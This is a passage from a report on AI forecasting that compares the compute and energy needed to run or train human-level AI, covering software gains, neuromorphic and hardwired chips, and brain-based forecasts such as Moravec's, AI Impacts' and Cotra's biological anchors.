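| 13 | 1.8 | Roodman's whole figure |

The last row is wrong as a forecast of the FLOP/s needed, because it counts cheaper chips and lower profits as software improvements. Cheaper chips do still lower the cost of the system. If *g* is 3 and chips also deliver 30% more FLOP/s per dollar each year, the compute needed falls 100-fold in 4.2 years and the cost falls about 300-fold.

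A constant *g* is also a strong assumption. Suppose the software gain is threefold in the first year, but each year's gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is only 80% of the one before. The yearly gains are then 3, 2.4, 2.0 and so on, and the hundredfold reduction takes eight years instead of four. If each gain is 75% of the one before, the total reduction never exceeds 81-fold and the system never reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One or two years of data would not be enough to distinguish the 80% rate from the 75% rate.

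### Whether the savings apply to everything people do

A benchmark tests a much narrower range of abilities than human-level AI requires. Developers can make a small model that does well on science questions, but the compute a human-level system needs depends on its most demanding task. If better software cuts the compute needed for nine tasks a thousandfold but doesn't reduce it for the tenth, the whole system may need as much compute as before.

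Costs fall at very different rates. Roodman and Bye report annual declines of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the cost of a given score on FrontierMath changed little for a long time, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Gundlach and colleagues found that even within one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

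Work outside benchmarks has other costs. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary listed failed attempts, programs that check the output, and the person who approves it, and expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. Repeated attempts and automatic checks count toward the FLOP/s that a system needs, but the person's time doesn't.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord suggests that models probably need a minimum number of parameters to work well as general agents, however developers distil them. That would set a minimum compute per token, and further savings would have to come from using fewer tokens.

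### How much room is left

There must be a minimum amount of compute that software can reach, because a given computer can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them is the best. We can't tell from this how far current software is from that minimum.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. It starts from the compute a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years), and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, matching the efficiency of human learning could improve software by at least five orders of magnitude.

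The rest comes from improving on the brain. People spend little of their lives studying, much of what they learn from is poor, and biology limited what evolution could produce. Davidson and Houlden, whose estimate the note uses, think these factors are worth another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The top of that range is hard to believe if it means training the same abilities with less compute. Ten orders of magnitude below a human lifetime's compute is 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a V100 can do in one second. By the usual rule, that would train a model with a billion parameters on about 17,000 tokens, roughly a long magazine article. A completely different kind of program might need less compute than the rule implies, but it would still have to learn everything a person knows from some source. The bottom of the range, four orders of magnitude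 below a lifetime, is less extreme at 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 12 days on the same chip.

The note is also about training, so its 12 orders of magnitude can't be subtracted from the compute needed to run a human-level system. By the square-root rule, they would correspond to about six orders of magnitude in running compute, though nobody has tested that rule over nearly so wide a range.

Evidence from language models suggests much smaller gains within the current approach. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer and its correct settings. He takes this as some evidence that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach can do. He still expects very large savings, but from a new kind of AI that would need little compute to train.

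AI systems that do AI research might find improvements that people have missed. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, they probably couldn't do so quickly without much more compute, because some of the best inventions show their value only in large training runs. Even so, its author gives roughly a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in one year once AI had fully taken over the research.

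## How brain-inspired hardware could lower the cost

Better hardware usually reduces the energy, money or data movement each operation requires without changing the number of operations a task needs, which better software can reduce. A system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a GPU will probably need about the same on a more efficient chip, but its electricity bill could be far smaller.

Neuromorphic chips aim for such savings by imitating parts of the nervous system, and FLOP/s is a poor measure of their performance. A spiking chip mostly adds small whole numbers, and these additions don't count as FLOP. An analogue chip can multiply by passing a current through a resistor, without digital arithmetic. In principle, a machine rated at zero FLOP/s could therefore run human-level AI. Estimates of the FLOP/s needed for human-level AI describe what an ordinary digital computer would need. A better way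 to compare that computer with a neuromorphic one is to run the same task on both and measure the energy, time and money each requires.

### Where the savings come from

A GPU keeps most of a model in separate memory chips and has to fetch the model's weights whenever it uses them. Designers can avoid this by putting memory beside the processing units. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes NorthPole, an IBM research chip with 256 cores. Each core stores part of a model, so only inputs and outputs have to travel on and off the chip.

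A chip can also save energy by working only when a signal arrives. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) used the chip to run a network that recognises hand gestures. Each core switched to high power only when many spikes arrived, which used 28% less energy than running at high power throughout. Skipping inactive neurons also reduces the number of operations, but a program on an ordinary chip could skip them too. GPUs gain little from skipping neurons because they process numbers in large blocks.

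Analogue chips use physics to do arithmetic. A crossbar is a grid of wires with a resistor at each crossing. Input voltages enter along the rows, and each resistor's conductance represents a weight. The current through each resistor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents in each column add up by themselves. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 wires does a million multiplications at once. But analogue signals are noisy, and the results usually have to be converted back to digital form. According to *Physical Foundation Models*, the largest programmable crossbars store only about a million parameters each, and engineers still struggle to set the weights accurately.

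The most extreme option is to build the weights permanently into the chip. The chip then needs no circuits for changing the weights, and multiplying by a constant takes much simpler hardware than multiplying by an arbitrary number.

### The energy used to move a number

Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, a simulator of spiking networks on neuromorphic chips, cite 4.6 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total. They estimate that a spike arriving at a synapse on Intel's Loihi 2 chip takes about 23 pJ, nearly all of it for reading the weight from memory on the chip. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes about 1,300 pJ, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. These figures give the following energy for each connection in a network:

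| Where the weight comes from | Energy per connection |
|---|---|
| Memory outside the chip, fetched for one user | 1,300 + 4.6 ≈ 1,305 pJ |
| Memory outside the chip, fetched once for 100 users | 13 + 4.6 ≈ 18 pJ |
| Memory on the chip, every input active | 23 pJ |
| Memory on the chip, one input in ten active | 2.3 pJ |

The numbers come from different generations of chips and different number formats, so only large differences between them are meaningful. They also exclude the energy a GPU uses to move data within the chip. Still, storing weights on the chip appears to save a lot of energy when there is one user and little when there are many, because a GPU can use each weight it fetches for all of them. Spiking chips replace each multiplication with an addition, which saves less than 4 pJ, so they save energy mainly when most neurons are silent.

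Researchers often overlook the energy that memory uses. Of 17 recent papers on spiking networks that Oh and Lee surveyed, 13 counted each arriving spike as a single addition using 0.9 picojoules, and none measured energy on neuromorphic hardware. For three published image-recognition networks, the simulator gave totals 30 to 78 times higher than the papers had reported. The estimate for one network rose from 4.5 to 353 millijoules per image. The simulator's figures are also uncertain, because on one audio task it predicted 11 to 22 times less power than Intel had measured on Loihi 2. The gap between reported and actual energy use could therefore be even larger.

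### Machines for simulating brains

The largest neuromorphic machines can run spiking networks with billions of neurons. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Other large machines include Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025, and TU Dresden's SpiNNaker2 machine, which fills eight racks.

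| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 1.7–2.9 kW |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | Over 2 billion | 2 kW |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 35,000 | 5 billion | Up to 77 kW |

The power figures for Hala Point and the Dresden machine, and Dresden's neuron count, are extrapolated from a single chip. The power figures exclude cooling and other equipment. All the neuron counts are capacities, which don't show that anyone has run a useful network of that size. Scholze and colleagues say the software for using the whole Dresden machine is still in development. Zhejiang University reports that its team has run a DeepSeek language model and simulations based on the brains of several animals.

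These machines fall much further short of a human brain in synapses than in neurons. Loihi 2 supports up to 120 million synapses per chip, so Hala Point has about 120 for each neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 in a human brain. Storing a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take 1.4 million Loihi 2 chips. At 1.5 to 2.5 W each, they would draw 2 to 3.5 megawatts (MW).

Even that assumes very simple synapses. Loihi 2 has 31 megabytes of memory, or about two bits for each of 120 million synapses. The more detailed brain simulation that would fit on 44,000 H100s needs 3.5 petabytes. Holding that in Loihi 2's own memory would take over 110 million chips and at least 170 MW, while the H100s would draw about 31 MW. Fast on-chip memory takes up far more space per bit than ordinary memory, so a neuromorphic machine could use more power than GPUs to simulate detailed synapses. SpiNNaker2 can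 use up to 8 gigabytes of external memory per chip, but fetching data from it uses up much of the energy saved, and the chip's software for spiking networks can't use that memory yet.

A neuromorphic machine in Dresden may already match the brain's throughput, measured in spike arrivals per second. Each of its 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips can process 1.8 billion a second, so together they could in theory process 6 × 10¹³. That is within AI Impacts' range for the brain, 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. Researchers still wouldn't expect the machine to do what a person can do, because nobody knows what network to run on it.

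Chips that are good at simulating brains don't necessarily make AI cheaper. Spiking chips are good at sending many small messages along irregular connections, while leading AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. NorthPole is good at those multiplications, but it isn't a spiking chip and would be a poor choice for simulating a brain.

### Running AI on these chips

The clearest results come from small networks that respond to a stream of signals. Speck, a chip that combines an event-driven camera with a spiking processor, uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026). In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart using less than a thousandth of the energy an ordinary processor needed. A GPU also used about 1,000 times as much energy as Loihi 2, but that comparison isn't fair because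 the GPU ran a different version of the simulation with different number formats.

Small tasks can also make the savings look bigger than they are. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), the SpiNNaker2 chip used less energy than a processor or a GPU to run a network, but moving data on and off the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the other machines.

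Scholze and colleagues made one of the fairest comparisons with a GPU. They ran six layers from ordinary neural networks on SpiNNaker2 and on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, using 8-bit numbers on both.

| Type of layer | Energy on SpiNNaker2 | Energy on A100 | How much longer SpiNNaker2 took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 0.06 mJ | 1.3 mJ | 9 times |
| Fully connected, large | 0.8 mJ | 2.6 mJ | 39 times |
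| Convolution 1 | 2.2 mJ | 7.0 mJ | 57 times |
| Convolution 2 | 2.3 mJ | 4.6 mJ | 100 times |
| Matrix–matrix 1 | 2.4 mJ | 1.6 mJ | 265 times |
| Matrix–matrix 2 | 17 mJ | 4.2 mJ | 720 times |

SpiNNaker2 used less energy on four of the six layers, but it was always slower. It did worst at multiplying two large tables of numbers, which is much of what a language model does when it processes a long text or serves many users. It spent most of its time on those layers fetching data from external memory. On a small language model designed for event-driven hardware, it used 0.065 J per run, compared with 1.19 J for the A100, but took eight times as long.

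In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter language model for the chip. Each weight is −*c*, 0 or *c*, where *c* is a constant, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. They estimated that Loihi 2 would use 0.4 J per generated token. The same model used about 10 J on an H100, and similar-sized models used 0.7 to 1.2 J on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and other devices.

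The H100 result mostly shows how inefficient a large GPU is when it runs a tiny model for one user. The H100 generated only about 13 tokens a second. When it processed a 16,000-token text in parallel, it used 0.9 mJ per token, a quarter of Loihi 2's 3.7 mJ. The Loihi 2 figures are also preliminary estimates, based on running one block of the model. The model was also weak, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, while one of the models run on the Jetson, with 500 million parameters, averaged 51.1%.

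According to *SpikeMLLM* (2026), later work on Loihi 2 reports up to ten times less energy than small GPUs and four times their speed. That gain is useful for a battery-powered device, but the leading models don't run on small GPUs.

Of these chips, NorthPole has run the largest language models. A rack of 288 cards uses 30 kW and can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each serving 28 users at once and giving each user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. The rack therefore produces 30,000 tokens a second, using about 1 J per token. By the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so an H100 working at 20% of its peak speed would produce about 12,000 tokens a second. If it and its share of the server used 1 kW, that would be less than 0.1 J per token. This rough estimate suggests that NorthPole's main advantage on such models is speed for each user. NorthPole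 is more energy-efficient on smaller networks. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its cards used about 0.02 J per token, and on image recognition it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

Memory limits NorthPole too. Each chip holds 224 megabytes, so the whole rack stores less than a single H100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, would need 440 cards. A model with 10¹⁵ parameters, at four bits each, would need over two million cards.

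### The case for staying with GPUs

In Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022), the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubted that imitating the brain's hardware would beat "exploiting the progress of digital technology". Nvidia's H100 GPU, from 2022, does about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the V100, from 2017, for a little over twice the power. If a neuromorphic chip were three times as efficient as today's GPUs, newer GPUs could match it before anyone had written good software for it.

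AI models and GPUs have also developed together. *Physical Foundation Models* points out that the transformer succeeded partly because it relies on the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do well. A new kind of chip has to run models designed for GPUs, or researchers have to develop equally good models that suit it.

Spiking networks are hard to train. Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to produce small changes in the error. But a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Researchers get around this by treating the jump between not firing and firing as smooth during training, which works but introduces errors. Some supposedly spiking models hardly use spikes. In SpikeGPT, a language model with 216 million parameters, only about one in 30,000 signals at the synapses comes from a spike, according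 to Oh and Lee, and the rest carry ordinary numbers.

Using less electricity may not save much money. An H100 draws up to 700 W. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 7 cents an hour, or 3.5% of a rental price of $2 an hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled the electricity use, free power would cut the price by only 7%. A neuromorphic chip would also have to be cheaper to buy, and small production runs make that difficult.

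Matching the brain's efficiency would also improve on current hardware less than people often suppose. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule. (The paper gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but its result requires 500 trillion.) In the comparison by Scholze and colleagues, two neuromorphic chips, SpiNNaker2 and NorthPole, and a small conventional GPU, the Jetson Orin Nano, all perform about 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. If one 8-bit operation can replace one synaptic event, the brain is only about seven times as efficient as these devices, and the neuromorphic chips are no closer to it than the GPU.

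### Where neuromorphic chips might still win

GPUs are efficient in data centres because they can process requests from many users together, but a robot has only one stream of input and has to respond immediately. Olin-Ammentorp argues that AI will need more brain-like hardware to work well in such conditions. In 2022, the neuromorphic engineer Giacomo Indiveri similarly recommended brain-like chips for jobs such as detecting falls at home or monitoring medical signals. LeCun agreed that they could be useful for sensors, so the disagreement is about large models.

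Scholze and colleagues think large models may become better suited to neuromorphic chips. Some researchers are designing mixtures of experts with a million tiny experts, and GPUs handle such small, irregular pieces of work badly. SpiNNaker2 might do better, but nobody has shown this with a model that competes with the best ones.

Power could also matter more than its price suggests. *Physical Foundation Models* reports that AI in data centres already uses 44 gigawatts and may need more than 150 by 2030. A company that can't get a bigger grid connection can run more AI only by using less energy per task, however cheap electricity is.

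Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new and possibly neuromorphic kind of chip. Even if the project succeeds, a replacement for GPUs could be more than a decade away.

### Building a model into the hardware

Chips with fixed weights could arrive sooner because they can run existing models. The startup Taalas has made one, called HC1, that runs an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. HC1 produces about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU and with a tenth of the power, according to *Physical Foundation Models*.

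Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a set of 16 chips for gpt-oss-120b but did not build it. Each of the model's weights has four bits, so it can take only 16 values. Suppose two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have the same weight *a*. Then:

*ax*₁ + *ax*₂ = *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The chip can add up all the inputs that share a weight, then multiply the sum by that weight once. An artificial neuron with 2,880 inputs then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. In this case the hardware reduces both the number of operations and the energy each one uses.

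A simple version of this design would cost about $6 billion just for the masks that print circuits onto silicon, because every chip would have a different pattern. Liu and colleagues instead put the weights in the upper layers of wiring, so the chips can share most of their masks. They estimate that development would cost $184 million, plus $44 million each time the weights change.

Their estimated energy efficiency is about 1,000 times that of an H100, but their estimated advantage in work per dollar is only 9-fold with yearly updates and 13-fold without. Both advantages may be overestimated. The energy comparison assumes that an H100 produces 45 tokens a second. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, and an H100 can read that many from memory over 1,000 times a second. A well-run GPU should therefore produce many more tokens a second, even with one user.

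*Physical Foundation Models* goes much further and proposes replacing the digital circuits with a physical object. Its main example is a long glass rod whose tiny structural variations represent the weights. Laser pulses carry the input into one end, the glass changes them as they pass through, and detectors read the result at the other end. This process replaces trillions of digital multiplications, so the machine performs almost no FLOP.

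Most of the energy goes on getting signals in and out of the glass. The paper assumes that the number of signals grows only with the cube root of the number of parameters, so the advantage over GPUs increases with size:

| Parameters | Size of the glass | Energy per run, glass | Energy per run, GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm wide, 1 m long | 0.1 mJ | 1 J |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm wide, 10 m long | 1 mJ | 1,000 J |
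| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm wide, 100 m long | 10 mJ | 1 million J |

At talking speed, a model with 10¹⁵ parameters would need nearly 7 kW on GPUs but only 7 milliwatts in glass. If human-level AI needs that many parameters, as the paper suggests it might, this difference could determine whether a robot can carry the hardware to run it. But these are rough physics estimates for a device that nobody has designed in detail. They are also inconsistent. At the stated 100 pJ for each number going in or out, the smallest model would use about 0.002 mJ, a fiftieth of the figure in the table. That discrepancy is small compared with the claimed 10,000-fold advantage. A bigger concern is that the estimate assumes the light loses very little energy passing through the glass, which becomes harder to achieve as the rod gets longer.

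The model would also need training before it could be built into hardware, and the paper says nobody would adopt such hardware if training for it proved infeasible. Fixed weights also make it harder to learn new tasks, which human-level AI has to do. Such a system could keep recent information in a separate memory, or combine the fixed part with a smaller programmable one, as the paper proposes. Nobody yet knows how much of a human-level system could stay fixed.

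## What the distinction does to AI forecasts

Forecasters who use hardware prices to predict when human-level AI will arrive have variously set their target as the compute needed to match the brain's throughput, to simulate a brain, or to build human-level AI. The choice of target can move the predicted date by decades, or by only a few years if computing is getting cheaper very quickly.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

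In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive around the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002. Yudkowsky's critique, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), dates the hardware's arrival to 2008, but IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that year, 100 times Moravec's estimate. Yet in 2010 nobody had anything like strong AI, and programs still struggled to name the objects in ordinary photographs.

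In the dialogue, the character Moravec defends his date by saying that even two tenfold errors would shift it by only about seven years. This holds if computers nearly double in speed every year. But the argument covers only errors in the hardware trend and the estimate of the brain's computing power, and in 2010 the missing part was the software.

By the late 1990s Moravec had raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions per second and moved the date to the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, but thought nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person could do, so he based his date on when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough. Grace (2015) found this threshold puzzling, because a $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for three years costs only 16 cents an hour. She expected somebody to build an AI once the hardware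 cost about $1 million, which would bring Moravec's date forward by more than a decade.

The hardware part of this second forecast was fairly accurate. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, which performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, for about $1,600. AI also advanced enormously in the 2020s, but it came first as programs that write text and code rather than the humanlike robots Moravec expected. Developers trained those programs on thousands of data-centre chips, so the advance didn't depend on cheap personal hardware.

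In 2009 Moravec thought prices were falling more slowly, and he allowed another 20 or 30 years for human-level machines. All three of his forecasts therefore put them roughly 20 to 30 years away. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern among forecasters in general, who tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the prediction. The researchers note that the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions.

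Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass for a human in conversation by 2029, and chatbots can already fool many people. At Grace's 2015 prices, the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he estimated would have cost $1,000 an hour. Ten rented H100s now reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic for about $20 an hour.

### A date for each quantity

Grace treated hardware as competitive with a person once it cost $100 an hour, and assumed that computing prices fall tenfold every four years. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* also priced the brain's throughput, measured in TEPS, at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. AI Impacts later reported that recent prices had been falling only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The last column of the table uses the 16-year figure.

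| Figure for the brain | Cost per hour in 2015 | $100 an hour, tenfold fall every 4 years | Same, every 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, Moravec | $3 | 2009 | Before 2015 |
| Human-level AI, Kurzweil | $1,000 | 2019 | 2031 |
| Throughput in TEPS | $4,700–170,000 | 2022–2028 | 2042–2067 |
| Simulation, spiking network | $100,000 | 2027 | 2063 |
| Simulation, electrophysiology | $1 billion | 2043 | 2127 |
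| Simulation, metabolome | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2175 |

The spiking-network row uses Sandberg and Bostrom's printed figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Correcting it to 10¹⁹ would make the first date four years later and the second 16 years later. Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when a $1 million project could buy enough hardware for these three kinds of simulation. They got dates from 2019 to 2044 using the trend in supercomputers, and from 2042 to 2087 using the trend in ordinary computers.

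The date when simulating a brain becomes affordable could serve as a latest date for human-level AI, but only if somebody has also worked out the right model and scanned a brain in enough detail. The date when computers match the brain's throughput is neither an earliest nor a latest date for human-level AI.

Grace pointed out that we also learn something when one of these dates passes without the predicted change. If Moravec's figure was right, the hardware became cheap enough in about 2009, but no robot revolution followed. So either his figure was too low or hardware matters much less than software.

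### AI Impacts' formula

AI Impacts turned this kind of forecast into a formula in 2017:

years = log(*H* ÷ *C*) ÷ log(*R*)

*H* is the FLOP/s per dollar that hardware needs to match a brain at a human's price, *C* is the FLOP/s per dollar that existing hardware provides, and *R* is the factor by which *C* grows each year.

To find *H*, it started with its estimate of the brain's throughput, converted from TEPS to 1–34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It took a person's work to cost $100 an hour. Over three years of continuous use, that comes to about $2.6 million, so hardware has to provide between 0.4 × 10¹⁰ and 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 × 10⁹ to 30 × 10⁹. The growth factor *R* was between 1.16 and 1.78. The two extremes are:

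Earliest: log(0.4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 30 × 10⁹) ÷ log 1.16 ≈ −14 years

Latest: log(13 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.3 × 10⁹) ÷ log 1.16 ≈ 41 years

Counting from 2017, the hardware would arrive between 2003 and 2058. Both ends use the slow growth rate, which makes the range as wide as possible. With the faster rate, *R* = 1.78, the same inputs give about −3.5 to 10.5 years, or 2013 to 2028.

AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. It estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

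It is hard to say which of these happened. $100 an hour rents 50 H100s at $2 an hour each, and their combined peak of about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic is within AI Impacts' range for the brain. But that range came from supercomputers designed for 64-bit arithmetic, in which the same chips reach only about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By that count, human-level hardware still costs 3 to 100 times more than $100 an hour.

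### How much an error in the brain figure matters

If the compute requirement is ten times larger, the forecast date is log 10 ÷ log *R* years later. The table shows this delay for several growth rates, and the spread in dates that results from Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

| Yearly growth in what a dollar buys | Delay from a tenfold error | Spread from Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|
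| 1.16 (hardware, slow) | 15.5 years | 62 years |
| 1.78 (hardware, fast) | 4 years | 16 years |
| 3 (software alone) | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 13 (Roodman's whole figure) | 0.9 years | 3.6 years |

If hardware is the only thing improving, and it improves slowly, the difference between the compute needed to match the brain's throughput and the compute needed to simulate it can determine whether a forecast for human-level AI falls in this century. If the total cost falls 13-fold a year, a tenfold error in the compute estimate shifts the forecast by less than a year.

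The last row is probably too optimistic for a system that doesn't exist yet. Roodman's figure describes scores that some model has already reached, and nobody can observe the cost of a human-level system falling until one exists.

Most of the 13-fold fall probably comes from software, so a forecaster who uses such a fast rate is treating the brain figure as a guess about how much compute the first system will need, rather than as a fixed target.

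### From running to training

This report has so far discussed only the compute needed to run a system, but a computer that can run human-level AI may be far too slow to train it in a reasonable time.

The simplest way to get a training figure from the brain is to add up what a brain does while it grows up. Byrnes suggests multiplying Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by about a billion seconds, or roughly 32 years:

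10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Forecasters call this the lifetime anchor. Some people object that evolution also trained the brain, over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks the genome is more like the code a programmer writes before training begins. Nobody inherits knowledge of Mandarin, for example, so a child has to learn it from experience.

Several AI systems have already used more compute than this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth of a lifetime. GPT-4 took about 10²⁵, or ten lifetimes. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took

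6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Companies rarely disclose the compute used for their newest models, but Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If that growth continued after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training runs of late 2026 used between 2 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to thousands of lifetimes of brain activity. They would exceed one lifetime even if matching the brain took 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

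So 10²⁴ FLOP wasn't enough with the methods of 2023. One reason is that people learn from much less data than AI models do. Somebody who listened to speech for eight hours a day at 200 words a minute would hear about a billion words in 30 years, or two billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 7,000 times as many. A person also gets information through sight and touch, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that current training methods are far less efficient than the brain. The lifetime anchor is better evidence of how little compute training could take with methods as good as the brain's than of how much it will take.

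### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the compute needed to train an AI from the compute needed to run it. TAI stands for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra began with a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. She raised it to 10¹⁶ for a transformative model because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. The higher figure is her forecast of the compute such a model would actually use.

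She then estimated how many parameters such a model would have. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought a model would have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to keep up with a person, since people say about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

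The training compute then follows from this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the compute the model uses for each second of experience, and *H*, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of samples of that length needed to train the model, which grows with the number of parameters *P*. Cotra estimated *K* and α from theory and from experiments with existing networks.

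The horizon, or how much time each training example covers, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but skills such as long-term planning might need feedback over years, because natural selection shaped human abilities over whole generations. Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁵ examples. If each example covers one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ FLOP. If each covers a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it takes 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's median estimates likewise ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon.

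The running compute is the same at both ends of that range, so most of the spread doesn't come from how much processing the brain does. Even the low end is ten million times Byrnes's lifetime figure. Cotra thought in 2020 that models with short horizons could automate a lot of work, including customer service and routine programming.

She called these estimates the neural network anchors, one each for short, medium and long horizons. She also used the lifetime anchor and two others. Epoch AI describes the evolution anchor as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

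Finally, Cotra estimated when someone could afford each amount of training, allowing for cheaper computing, better algorithms and larger budgets. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks estimates of the brain's computation are almost useless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but being able to supply a computer with 20 watts doesn't mean engineers can build human-level AI. AI might differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses electricity.

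He divides the problem into three parts: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power human-level AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power, but nobody has a comparable graph of knowledge about intelligence, and researchers know almost nothing about the third part. An error in any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast.

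Yudkowsky makes one confident claim about the third part, that a good enough programmer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. His main argument is that neurons are slow. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so anything the brain does quickly has to take no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing huge numbers of things at once. A fast computer can do 1,000 parallel operations one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always do 1,000 sequential operations at once. A spreadsheet built out of processors that took only 100 steps a second might need a billion of them, though a spreadsheet doesn't inherently need that much work.

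This is a good reason to think that the minimum is below the brain's throughput for some tasks, but it is weak evidence about the achieved amount, which determines when AI arrives. The 20-watt comparison is less convincing because every program needs some computation to do a task, so compute is more closely tied to ability than electricity is. But forecasts depend on the ratio between the computation a brain does and the computation a program needs, and nobody knows that ratio.

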